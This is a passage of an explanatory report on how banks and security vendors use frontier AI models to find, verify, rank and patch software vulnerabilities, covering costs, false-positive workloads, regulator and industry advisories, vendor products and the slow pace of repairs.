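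Moynihan also mentioned a "couple hundred million plus" in third-quarter spending. That figure includes work on anti-money-laundering rules, for which regulators had just fined the bank, so it isn't the cost of Mythos alone. Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities* notes that the bank did not disclose how many vulnerabilities it found or patched. According to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*, Moynihan didn't say how serious they were either, and Mythos was only one of the models the bank used. Outsiders therefore can't work out what the bank paid per flaw or how much Mythos contributed.

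Moynihan expects the cost to fall, because "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much". John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, objected in Global Security Mag that this treats flaws like Easter eggs, which you can collect until none are left, whereas software keeps changing and acquiring new ones. Both have a point, because a bank can work through its old flaws but will keep getting new ones. Stronger models also find flaws that earlier models missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox after Mozilla had fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found. The same will probably happen in a bank's code, so the cost may fall slowly and may rise again each time a better model arrives.

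#### Europe and Asia

Banks outside the United States have disclosed less, partly because they got access to the models later or not at all. The best evidence that British firms are testing such models is a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator. Firms told the FCA that the models were helping them find, check and rank vulnerabilities, and that they were finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond. The review doesn't name the firms or the models, and British banks still had no access to Mythos in mid-July, so some of this experience may come from other models.

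### From a list of systems to a repair

The FCA's review and the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) were both published on 2 September, according to TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*. The Bank's article summarises what firms have discussed in a forum on frontier AI. Neither document sets rules, but together they give a fairly clear picture of how firms test and use the models. Both are mostly about the harness, the collection of tools, data, controls and procedures around a model that makes its output usable.

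A bank needs a list of its systems before it runs a model on them. The list should show what each system does, what it connects to, whether anyone can reach it from the internet, and who is responsible for it, so that there is someone to send the findings to. The South Korean breaches show the risk of an incomplete list, since the attackers targeted broker and staff systems that the official checks had left out.

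The bank then chooses which code to scan. The model finds more flaws if it has the source code, the security design and a description of the surrounding systems, but this information would also help a thief, so firms consider withholding some code, intellectual property or whole business areas from the model. Some start with one narrow use to see whether their staff can handle the findings before they scan more.

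The model normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect customers. This might be a copy of the bank's systems filled with made-up accounts. Firms generally consider it riskier to put a model on a live network, particularly with its safeguards loosened. But a copy may differ from the live system in ways that affect the results. If it lacks the live system's firewall, for example, the model may report an attack that the firewall would stop.

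In some scanning systems, several agents each look for one type of flaw, then cross-check their findings before a person sees them. A bank can also use one tool to find flaws and another to check them, which helps if the tools make different mistakes. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake about the code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Specialists then have to confirm each finding. For the correction screen, a tester would approve a transfer on the copy, change the receiving account and see whether the altered payment goes out. She would also ask someone who knows the payments business whether the bank ever intends to allow such a change. The model can't determine this from the code alone, because a dangerous feature can look the same as a deliberate one.

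Once a bank confirms a flaw, it has to decide how urgently to fix it. Many firms start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Several firms told the FCA that they now rely more on how much disruption an attacker could cause by following a whole path through their systems. They look at whether the attacker can reach the flaw, what he needs beforehand, which protections could stop him and which service would be disrupted. This is sensible because attackers can chain flaws together, but it takes far more knowledge of the bank than looking up a score.

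Finally, the finding goes to the team that owns the system, preferably through the bank's existing repair process. The team needs the evidence and a deadline, and after the repair someone should repeat the original test to confirm that the flaw is gone. Making the repair quickly is a separate and often larger problem.

Firms told the FCA that the value they get depends less on the model than on this whole arrangement. The choice of model matters too, since Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits for Firefox than Opus 4.6 did in the same test. But a bank that has nobody to check 1,000 findings won't benefit much from a model that produces 2,000.

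### An invented example: 1,000 findings

The bank and figures in this example are invented. A mid-sized bank runs a model on its own code and gets 1,000 candidate findings after software merges the duplicates. Its ten reviewers each take an hour to check a finding, so together they check 75 a day.

The reviewers first look up each finding's location in the list of systems, which takes almost no time. They find that 150 findings are in systems an outsider can reach, such as the mobile app and the website. The other 850 are in internal systems and can wait a little. The reviewers check the 150 in two days and reject 90 as false, which leaves 60 real flaws.

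Of those 60 flaws, 45 are in services that hold no customer data and move no money, such as the page that finds the nearest branch. For 10 of the other 15, an attacker would first have to defeat another protection that the bank has recently tested. The remaining five need action today.

The model's output also includes a possible attack that chains two flaws. The first, in the branch finder, lets an outsider make its server send requests to other machines. The second is that an internal server holding loan applications accepts any request from the branch finder's server. The reviewers had set aside the first flaw as harmless and hadn't yet checked the second. They now test the two together and find that an outsider could download the applications. Fixing either flaw blocks the attack, so this adds one job, for a total of six.

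The bank can act on a flaw the same day without patching it. For example, it could switch off the branch finder for a week and few customers would mind, but it can't do that with card payments.

The order of the checks made a big difference. If the reviewers had checked the findings in random order, they would have needed more than 13 working days for all 1,000, and an urgent flaw would have waited nearly seven days on average. The list of systems saved that time, which is a good reason to make one even before the bank has a model.

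#### What the false-positive rate changes

Here, the false-positive rate is the share of reported findings that are false. Statisticians usually use the term for the share of sound code that a test wrongly flags. In the example, the rate was 60 per cent. If each check takes *c* hours and a fraction *f* of the findings are false, the bank needs *c*/(1 − *f*) hours of checking for each real flaw. Suppose also that each real flaw takes ten hours to repair and test.

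| False-positive rate | Real flaws | Checking hours | Checking hours per real flaw | Repair hours | Share of all hours spent on false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 9,000 | 1% |
| 60% | 400 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 4,000 | 12% |
| 95% | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 63% |

A more accurate model gives this bank more work. If the share of false findings falls from 60 to 10 per cent, reviewers still have to check all 1,000 findings, and the number of repairs more than doubles. The extra repairs are good for security because they fix flaws that were already there, but they may surprise a manager who bought the model to save labour. Firms told the FCA that even after experts had discounted a substantial proportion of the findings, the genuine ones could still put considerable pressure on repair teams.

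At a false-alarm rate of 95 per cent, the total workload is small, but reviewers reject 19 findings for every one they accept, and after a week they may well dismiss the real one. The bank can require a second tool to reproduce each finding on the copy before a person looks at it. This removes many false alarms but also some real flaws that are difficult to reproduce.

It's hard to know which row a real bank would be in, and the FCA gives no figure. A standard tool can weed out false reports of memory errors, but it doesn't help with the correction screen, which never crashes. Many of the flaws that matter to a bank don't cause crashes either, so false findings are probably more common in its own business software than in a browser.

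None of these figures include the flaws that the model missed. A bank could estimate the share that the model misses by putting 20 repaired flaws back into a test copy of its software and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 16, the model may miss roughly one in five similar flaws. The model is less likely to have memorised the answers than in a public benchmark, because a bank's own code isn't normally on the internet.

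### What the industry tells its members

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn one another of threats, responded to Mythos within two weeks. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated 19 April, makes nine recommendations. It begins with flaws firms already know about, because more findings were coming and nobody knew how soon attackers would get similar models.

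FS-ISAC later added lessons from members with access to frontier models. Its *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* lists 12 actions and is stricter on several points.

| | April advisory | Updated advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for repairs | Days, not weeks | Hours or days, depending on exposure and risk |
| Oldest acceptable software | Two major versions behind | One major version behind |
| Use of AI models | Whatever is available | Several models where appropriate, with procedures that work across providers |
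| Added actions | – | Managing open-source software, controlling high-risk accounts, securing AI agents |

The advice to make procedures work across providers looks wise after June, when American banks lost access to Mythos 5 overnight. A bank that had built everything around that model would have had to stop scanning or rebuild its harness.

Both versions tell firms to assume by default that attackers are exploiting a flaw or soon will be. Applied literally, this would make all 400 real flaws in the example urgent, and the bank still wouldn't know which to fix first. The rule only works together with another FS-ISAC recommendation, to give more weight to flaws that outsiders can reach, however hard they are to exploit. FS-ISAC also warns firms not to assume that other protections are enough where a patch exists, whereas the FCA lists such protections among the things to consider when ranking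 flaws. In the example, these protections kept 10 flaws off today's list. Relying on them seems defensible for a few days if someone has tested them, but not for a year.

In early June, Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) published equivalent guidance that combines what industry and public bodies had said about frontier models, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). CMORG brings together financial firms, the authorities and the NCSC, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The guidance says that repairs may have to take days instead of weeks, and in some cases hours. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) adds that firms should balance fast patching against its effect on services. CMORG calls the guidance a practical baseline against which firms can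 assess themselves, and expects to revise it as the models improve.

The two documents give very similar repair times. CMORG puts more explicit emphasis on the risk that a rushed patch will interrupt a service, a fair concern after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

#### Firms without the strongest models

FS-ISAC advises these firms to "use what you can get". It reasons that each generation of models will probably find more flaws than the last, so a firm can still reduce its exposure with an older model before attackers get a better one. The evidence from Firefox partly supports this, since Opus 4.6 found flaws there that were worth fixing, even though it missed most of what Mythos later found.

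Much of the remaining advice requires no frontier model at all:

- Install the patches that already exist, beginning with systems that face the internet.
- Keep a current list of systems, suppliers and connections.
- Replace software that its makers no longer support.
- Divide the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily move to another.
- Join suppliers' programmes that give customers early or private access to fixes.

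For a small bank, these are probably worth more than a scan. In May, one of Reuters' sources said that smaller banks also lacked the processing power to use Mythos. The source presumably meant the machines a bank needs for test copies and checks, since the model itself runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers. Prices have fallen a lot since then and any bank can now apply for access, but staff who can judge the findings are still scarce.

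A small bank also depends on its suppliers to scan the programs it buys. The FCA suggests asking key suppliers how they are preparing for AI-discovered flaws and more patches. Some firms already ask suppliers how they check findings, notify customers and fix flaws. For example, FIS, which sells software to banks, is moving to monthly security patches and more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity as Mythos exposes hidden flaws, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). Its customers will have to be ready to test and install those patches every month.

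The large banks could help too. Reuters' sources said in May that these banks were sharing data on their findings with smaller banks. A month later, House Financial Services Committee Democrats asked six large banks, including Wells Fargo, how they were sharing the flaws and fixes with other American institutions. A warning about a flaw in JPMorgan's own ledger would be of little use to a savings bank in Ohio, but if both banks run the same payments program, a warning about that program lets the savings bank switch off the correction screen while the supplier writes a patch.

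## What do security vendors build with the models?

Most banks will use the strongest models through a security product they already pay for. A vendor that builds a model into its product makes the model available to thousands of customers at once, including small banks without the staff to run one themselves. The vendors that began working with Anthropic in August to add Mythos 5 to their products give the model one defined task in the background. Many of these vendors had already built tools on Anthropic's weaker Opus models, so some banks may get the stronger model through an ordinary update.

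The bank gives up some control in return, because the vendor picks the model and may not say which one. Some products read source code, some attack the bank's network to test it, and some watch for intruders. Vendors also scan their own software, and their customers benefit once they install the patches.

### Code scanning

Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning service, was still a test version in August. It scans with Mythos 5, but programmers repair the flaws in Claude Code, using whichever models their bank already has there. A bank could therefore find a flaw with Mythos 5 and repair it with a weaker model.

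*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that most of the flaws AI systems have publicly found are memory errors. The correction screen in the invented payments program has a different kind of flaw, called a logic bug. It lets someone change the receiving account after the second approval, which breaks a rule the bank may never have written down.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The model received the unrepaired code and had to produce an input that the faulty and repaired versions would handle differently. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

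| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model directs a tool that works out which inputs lead where | 0 | 2 |
| The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

A bank can use this result with little effort, because its staff know the rule about the second approval and can write it down so the model doesn't have to guess it. The gain may be smaller in practice. The test used code such as a database engine and an image decoder, where the correct output is clear, while a payments program has hundreds of rules, some of which contradict each other.

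The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without the rule. It may have memorized some of them, because Anthropic's latest models recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 when the researchers asked about them without showing any code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) is an outside comparison of eight models as reviewers of new code, not of vendors' products. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters of the flaws, with no significant difference between them. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so attackers can use a reviewer of the same quality. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, far more than would be expected if their mistakes were independent. A bank that buys a second scanner to cover the gaps in the first will gain little if both miss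 the same flaws.

The suggested patches need checking too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI and software flaws, concludes that agents have repaired real software without human help, and that the models reserved for selected partners made these repairs as correctly as experts. But *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) warns that a repair can stop the original exploit and still fail against the next one. For example, a model might remove the account field from the correction screen. A tester who only repeats the reported attack would approve that patch, even though the server still accepts a new account number from anyone who sends the request directly.

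Somebody also has to tell the real bugs from the convincing false ones. This took most of the effort when a team at the Ethereum Foundation scanned its software with AI, Mboizi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Nikos Baxevanis, a security engineer on the team, was surprised "how little of the work went into finding" the bugs.

### Automated penetration tests

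Automated penetration tests, such as Horizon3.ai's NodeZero, work much like ARTEX. They attack the bank's running systems, usually without the source code, and report any route they find.

This kind of test can find problems that a code scanner would miss. For example, the payments program might have no flaws, but the bank may have left a copy of it on a forgotten test server with the password "admin". A successful route is also hard to dispute, because the product used it to get in. After the repair, the bank can rerun the test to see whether the route is closed.

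Human testers typically visit once or twice a year, while a product can run every week and keep up as staff add servers and change settings. But a test that finds no route doesn't prove that none exists, because a different product, model or starting point, or a longer test, might find one. The bank also has to decide which systems the product may touch. If the bank excludes the broker portals to be safe, it repeats the omission that helped the attacker in South Korea.

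Microsoft includes attack simulation in a broader product called Perception. David Weston, a vice-president for AI security at the company, describes it in an interview in ynet's *מפעלי תקיפה" במקום האקרים*. Perception's "red" agents search a customer's network for gaps, "blue" agents examine alerts, and "green" agents make repairs, for instance by changing cloud settings or writing new detection rules. The product combines several models, which Weston doesn't name in the interview.

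### Detection and response

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are among the best-known vendors of products that detect intruders. A small program on each computer records who signs in, which programs start and where data goes. A central system compares these records with known signs of an attack and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Traditionally, an analyst then collects the related records and decides whether the alert is real.

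Weston says that fewer than half of Microsoft's customers can review all their alerts each day, even with large teams. A model can read every alert as it arrives. If a clerk's account signs in at 3 a.m. from a new computer and opens the correction screen, an agent could check within a minute whether the clerk is on shift, what else that computer has done, and whether anyone has changed a payment. In an attack that takes three hours, such fast checks could matter more than code scanning.

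According to Weston, the blue agents judge alerts as accurately as a human expert. The value of that claim to a buyer depends on how accuracy is measured. If a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day and five are real, an agent that dismisses every alert is right 99.95 per cent of the time but misses all five real ones. The bank needs to know how many of the five the agent would dismiss, and how many of the 9,995 false alerts it would pass to staff. If it passed on one per cent of the false alerts, analysts would have about 100 to read each day, which may be manageable.

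If a bank also lets an agent act, it might reasonably allow the agent to disconnect a laptop by itself but require it to check with a person before disconnecting the payments server. A mistake with the laptop annoys one employee, while a mistake with the server stops salary payments.

### Vendors' own software

Microsoft has published the most about scanning its own products. Its system, MDASH, uses more than 100 specialised agents, and The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* describes how they work. The system first maps the code and the places an outsider could reach. One set of agents marks suspicious passages, and another argues for and against each finding. The system then merges duplicates, and a last set of agents tries to trigger each flaw with a specially built input. Microsoft says MDASH combines leading models with smaller, cheaper ones, but it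 didn't name them when it announced the system in May.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH, the company's AI vulnerability scanner, found 16 new flaws in Windows' networking and sign-in software, four of them critical. Microsoft also reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws the company had planted in a small private test program, with no false alarms. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft gave no general false-positive rate and did not say how many candidate flaws it had sorted through to get the 16.

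By July, Microsoft was using MDASH across Windows to find flaws, draft fixes and check changes (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*). By October, 140 Windows flaws had been found with AI (ADSLZone, 2026, *Microsoft ya usa la inteligencia artificial para proteger Windows*). Microsoft has also used Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, according to a ProPublica story republished under Techdirt's *bug hunting* heading. Those figures come from a slide at an internal meeting, so they weren't meant as marketing.

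The Linux results are a better check on MDASH because Microsoft doesn't decide which fixes go into Linux. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) covers 59 reports to the maintainers, who had accepted 38 fixes by November. Thirty-three of the flaws received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The researchers also showed that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine through any one of eight flaws. Some of the reports without an accepted fix may be correct and still waiting for one.

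#### The 266 vulnerabilities

The largest figure has the least detail behind it. Two commentators told Khaleej Times that a Microsoft research paper of 2 December described 266 previously unknown vulnerabilities found with AI, and that all of them have since been patched. They did not say which software the flaws were in, how the researchers found and confirmed them, or what the work cost. The 266 may overlap with the 140 Windows flaws, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice. Banks benefit from the patches only if they install them.

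The costs reported in related work depend heavily on what is counted. ADSLZone gives an average model cost of $3.61 for Microsoft's crash tests on Linux. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI reported a cost of about $1,280 per flaw for a run that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and wrote patches for them. Making a program crash is only one step towards confirming and repairing a flaw, and neither figure includes the cost of staff to review the results.

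#### The model or the system around it?

Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage comes from the system around the model rather than from any single model, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view, since it is offering MDASH to a growing number of customers. De Wachter and colleagues offer some support for it. They searched more than 4,000 open-source projects on three desktop-class machines, using ordinary programs to choose suspicious functions and a small open-weight model to rank them. They confirmed 187 memory errors, 12 of them critical in the worst case.

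By itself, the small model could barely tell a faulty function from the repaired version, and stronger AI agents and people had to verify its suggestions. De Wachter and colleagues say that the system matters more than the model's size, but they call this an interpretation because they didn't compare models of different sizes. They also left out flaws in business logic and authorisation, such as the one in the correction screen. So a good system can make a weak model useful for finding memory errors, but a bank shouldn't assume that this holds for its payments software.

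### Do the products stop attacks?

All of this evidence is about finding flaws. Outsiders have confirmed some of it, including the Linux maintainers and, earlier in the year, Mozilla's engineers. None of the tests above measured whether a bank using one of these products suffers fewer or smaller break-ins. Weston's claims about alerts rest on what Microsoft sees at its own customers, who can't count break-ins that nobody detected.

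A convincing test would put the product on a realistic network, with security staff on duty, and have an independent team attack it with a strong model. The attackers would repeat the attacks with the product switched off and compare how often they got in, how far they got and how soon the staff noticed. The count of successful attacks should come from a record the vendor can't edit. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) takes this precaution when testing AI agents, using a separate program to log every crash of the target, whether or not the agent reports it.

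Comparing the vendor's customers with other banks would be easier but much less reliable, because banks that buy the newest products also tend to have more security staff and might have fewer break-ins anyway. Until somebody runs the harder test, a bank can run a small version of it with its own red team before signing a long contract.

### The vendor as a way in

Security products need a lot of access to a bank's systems. A detection product runs with administrator privileges on almost every computer. A code scanner sees the bank's source code and keeps a list of unfixed flaws, and a penetration-testing product stores working routes into the network. An attacker who breaks into the vendor may get all this for many banks at once.

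The products also have flaws. In May, Palo Alto Networks disclosed one that let attackers bypass the login check in PAN-OS, the software that runs its firewalls (Rapid7, 2026). *Recently Patched Barracuda Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November, attackers were exploiting two recently patched flaws in products from Barracuda, an email and network security company. The flaws could give attackers full control of a device.

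#### The Barracuda breach

Barracuda suffered a separate break-in that month, which began with a contractor. Kjoelen (2026) gives the company's own account in *Forty-four hours*. Barracuda had given the contractor, an AI company, a cloud access key for a project and did not cancel the key when the work ended. In October somebody broke into the contractor's systems and apparently found the key.

The attacker first used the key early on 1 November and within minutes was mapping what it could reach. Over the next day, he used each password or key he found to enter the next system, moving from cloud accounts to a data analysis system, then to source code and clusters of servers. Early on 2 November he spent nearly four hours extracting secrets from the company's software build system. By the end of that day he had touched about ten cloud accounts, and he left a hidden way to return. He also searched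 for cryptocurrency, but the servers held none.

Barracuda recognised ARTEX from the attacker's machine-like labels, the order of his steps and the tool's built-in search routines. Kjoelen rightly adds that this evidence shows how the attacker worked but doesn't identify him. Barracuda contacted customers it thought could be affected. It is unusually frank about the uncancelled key, but this is still the victim's own account.

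Barracuda had warned of this danger in February, when its own threat report described a ransomware attack that began with a supplier's account nobody had deactivated, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026). The report also found that 66 per cent of the incidents it studied involved a supplier or other third party, up from 45 per cent a year before. A key that expired automatically would have protected Barracuda better than the warning did. Its customers face a harder problem, because a bank's full list of suppliers would include Barracuda but probably not Barracuda's former contractor.

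#### When many banks share one product

A vendor can also fail without any attacker, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down for about 80 per cent of its customers. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) attributes the outage to a bug in a July update that appeared only under more load than Microsoft had tested. A customer who had tried the update for a week in July would have seen nothing wrong.

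Products built on the same AI model add another shared dependency. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, only a small group of organisations lost it. If dozens of vendors had built the model into their products, a similar shutdown could deprive thousands of banks of part of their protection at once. Vendors can prepare for this. Microsoft designed MDASH so that its engineers can swap models by changing the configuration, though a weaker replacement would presumably find fewer flaws.

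A bank could instead buy from two vendors that use different models. It would then have a backup if one failed, but a second company and its contractors would also have access to the bank's systems.

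## Why does fixing flaws take longer than finding them?

Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, the project's roughly 50 participants had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It said progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can check, report and patch them. Models can search code without stopping, but a repair has to pass through several organisations, and someone at each one has to decide that it is safe.

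### What became of the 10,000 flaws?

The published figures don't show how many of the flaws the participants have fixed. Anthropic's May update came in half the 90 days it had promised for a public report, but it gives no total for repairs to the participants' own software. A much larger count from October also lacks that total. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

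There is better information on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which is part of many products that banks buy. Anthropic scans this software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain each program, many of them volunteers. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and a message on Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, quotes the figures from May.

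| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, so it overstates how many useful repairs will follow.

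The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026)). Anthropic had said in May that few patches were known because maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies, because the 90 days for all 1,596 reports sent by May ran out in August. Even if every patch known in November had been for one of those reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 40 per cent of them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, since most of the reports went out unchecked at the maintainers' request.

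VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, gives an even lower number of repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. But VulnCheck had also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, so the ledger is probably incomplete. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably more accurate, though it is still far below 37,966.

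### Where the time goes

Somebody first has to confirm each flaw, which is slow. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Claude rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved the rating. Maintainers are stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, and found that Claude called 91.5 per cent of them serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

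A confirmed flaw may then wait before the maintainer hears of it. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Some of the others needed no report, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to send many of the rest. It also tries to agree on a pace with each project before sending a large batch, and in May some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Other people are looking too, and may find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also attributes the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger to waiting, but Anthropic's glossary defines those as flaws that its own models found more than once.

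A fix for a serious flaw takes two weeks to write on average. For the correction screen in the invented payments program, the programmer has to block changes to the receiving account while still letting clerks correct a misspelt name. Models help a good deal, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, but someone who knows the program still has to read them.

The supplier then has to release the patch, often on a fixed date along with other patches. If the flaw is in an open-source component, its maintainers release a fix first, and the supplier has to build that fix into its own product and test the product before banks receive the update.

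The bank still has to test the patch, approve it and wait for a permitted time to install it, such as a quiet weekend. A model can write tests and compare the results, but it can't take responsibility for the approval or shorten the wait.

The table puts invented numbers on all these steps, keeping the 20 days that the bank needed in the original example.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
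|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | 5 | 2 |
| Reaching the maintainer | 3 | 3 |
| Writing the fix | 14 | 4 |
| Waiting for the release | 7 | 7 |
| The bank's tests | 8 | 5 |
| Approval | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for a permitted time | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 33 |

AI makes the three technical steps more than twice as fast here, but it shortens the whole repair by only a third. Even if the model wrote a perfect fix instantly, the repair would still take 29 days. To shorten it much further, the people involved have to change their procedures, for instance by approving low-risk patches in advance or allowing changes every night.

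This also explains why some repairs go quickly. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to find a volunteer and agree on a date.

### A queue that keeps growing

Repairs take that many days only if somebody starts work at once, which is impossible when flaws arrive faster than people can fix them. Suppose a bank confirms 400 flaws a week and can repair 250. The queue grows by 150 a week, so 1,500 flaws are waiting after ten weeks. Clearing them would take six weeks even if the bank found nothing new. If the bank doubles its capacity to 500 but still finds 400 a week, the queue shrinks by only 100 a week and takes 15 weeks to clear.

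Suppose 20 of each week's 400 flaws are urgent, because an outsider can reach them and do serious harm. If the bank repairs flaws in the order they arrive, about 75 urgent ones are in the queue after ten weeks, and a new one waits six weeks to be repaired. If the bank ranks flaws by risk, it repairs all 20 urgent ones in the week they arrive and uses its other 230 weekly repairs for the rest. The queue still holds 1,500 flaws after ten weeks, but none is urgent.

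That is only true if the ranking is right. If reviewers misjudge one urgent flaw in ten, two a week go to the back of the queue, and after ten weeks there are 20 dangerous flaws that the bank may never get to. So the bank should rank its old flaws again whenever it learns something new, such as that criminals have begun to use one of them.

Real attacks suggest that severity alone is a poor basis for the ranking. In November, Microsoft patched a flaw in its email program Outlook that criminals were already exploiting. It was the only flaw in the release rated "moderate", and more than 1,000 others were rated higher. According to Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), this was the third month in a row in which the exploited flaw was rated below critical.

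The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by 10 November CISA had added only 217 flaws this year, out of some 95,000 newly catalogued. The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre recommends treating the flaws on the list as immediate priorities. But a flaw is listed only after somebody has noticed an attack that uses it. If models can turn a patch into an exploit within a day, attackers may be using a flaw well before it gets onto the list.

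### The patch wave

On 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He blamed technical debt, meaning the old shortcuts and neglected faults that suppliers had left in their products. He expected AI to bring about a "forced correction", Computer Weekly reported.

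The number of published flaws rose sharply within weeks. In June, 21 large software makers and projects published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in any month before the Mythos announcement, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch notes that part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws. By the second half of November, the catalogue had passed 100,000 new flaws for the year, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

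Microsoft's monthly fixes show the change most clearly. The figures are from IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026).

| Month | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 126 | 165 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

The last figure includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser, and other counts for November are close to 1,100. Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. In January and February, it had fixed fewer flaws than a year earlier.

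Microsoft bundles its fixes, so a bank doesn't have to install 1,235 separate patches. The November release fixed 174 Office flaws with seven updates and nine flaws in Microsoft's email server with one. The work therefore grows much more slowly than the number of flaws. But a bank can't easily install one urgent fix without the others in its bundle, and a larger bundle makes more changes that could cause problems.

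Suppliers will soon have less time as well. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing details of newly reported serious flaws, and 45 days for others. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Both argue that other models will soon find any flaw that one model can, so flaws no longer stay secret for three months. The researcher Marcus Hutchins objects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

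He has a point, since a deadline doesn't give a project more people to fix flaws. A 30-day limit seems reasonable for a company with paid programmers but harsh for a volunteer. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the current deadline.

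### What a bad update costs

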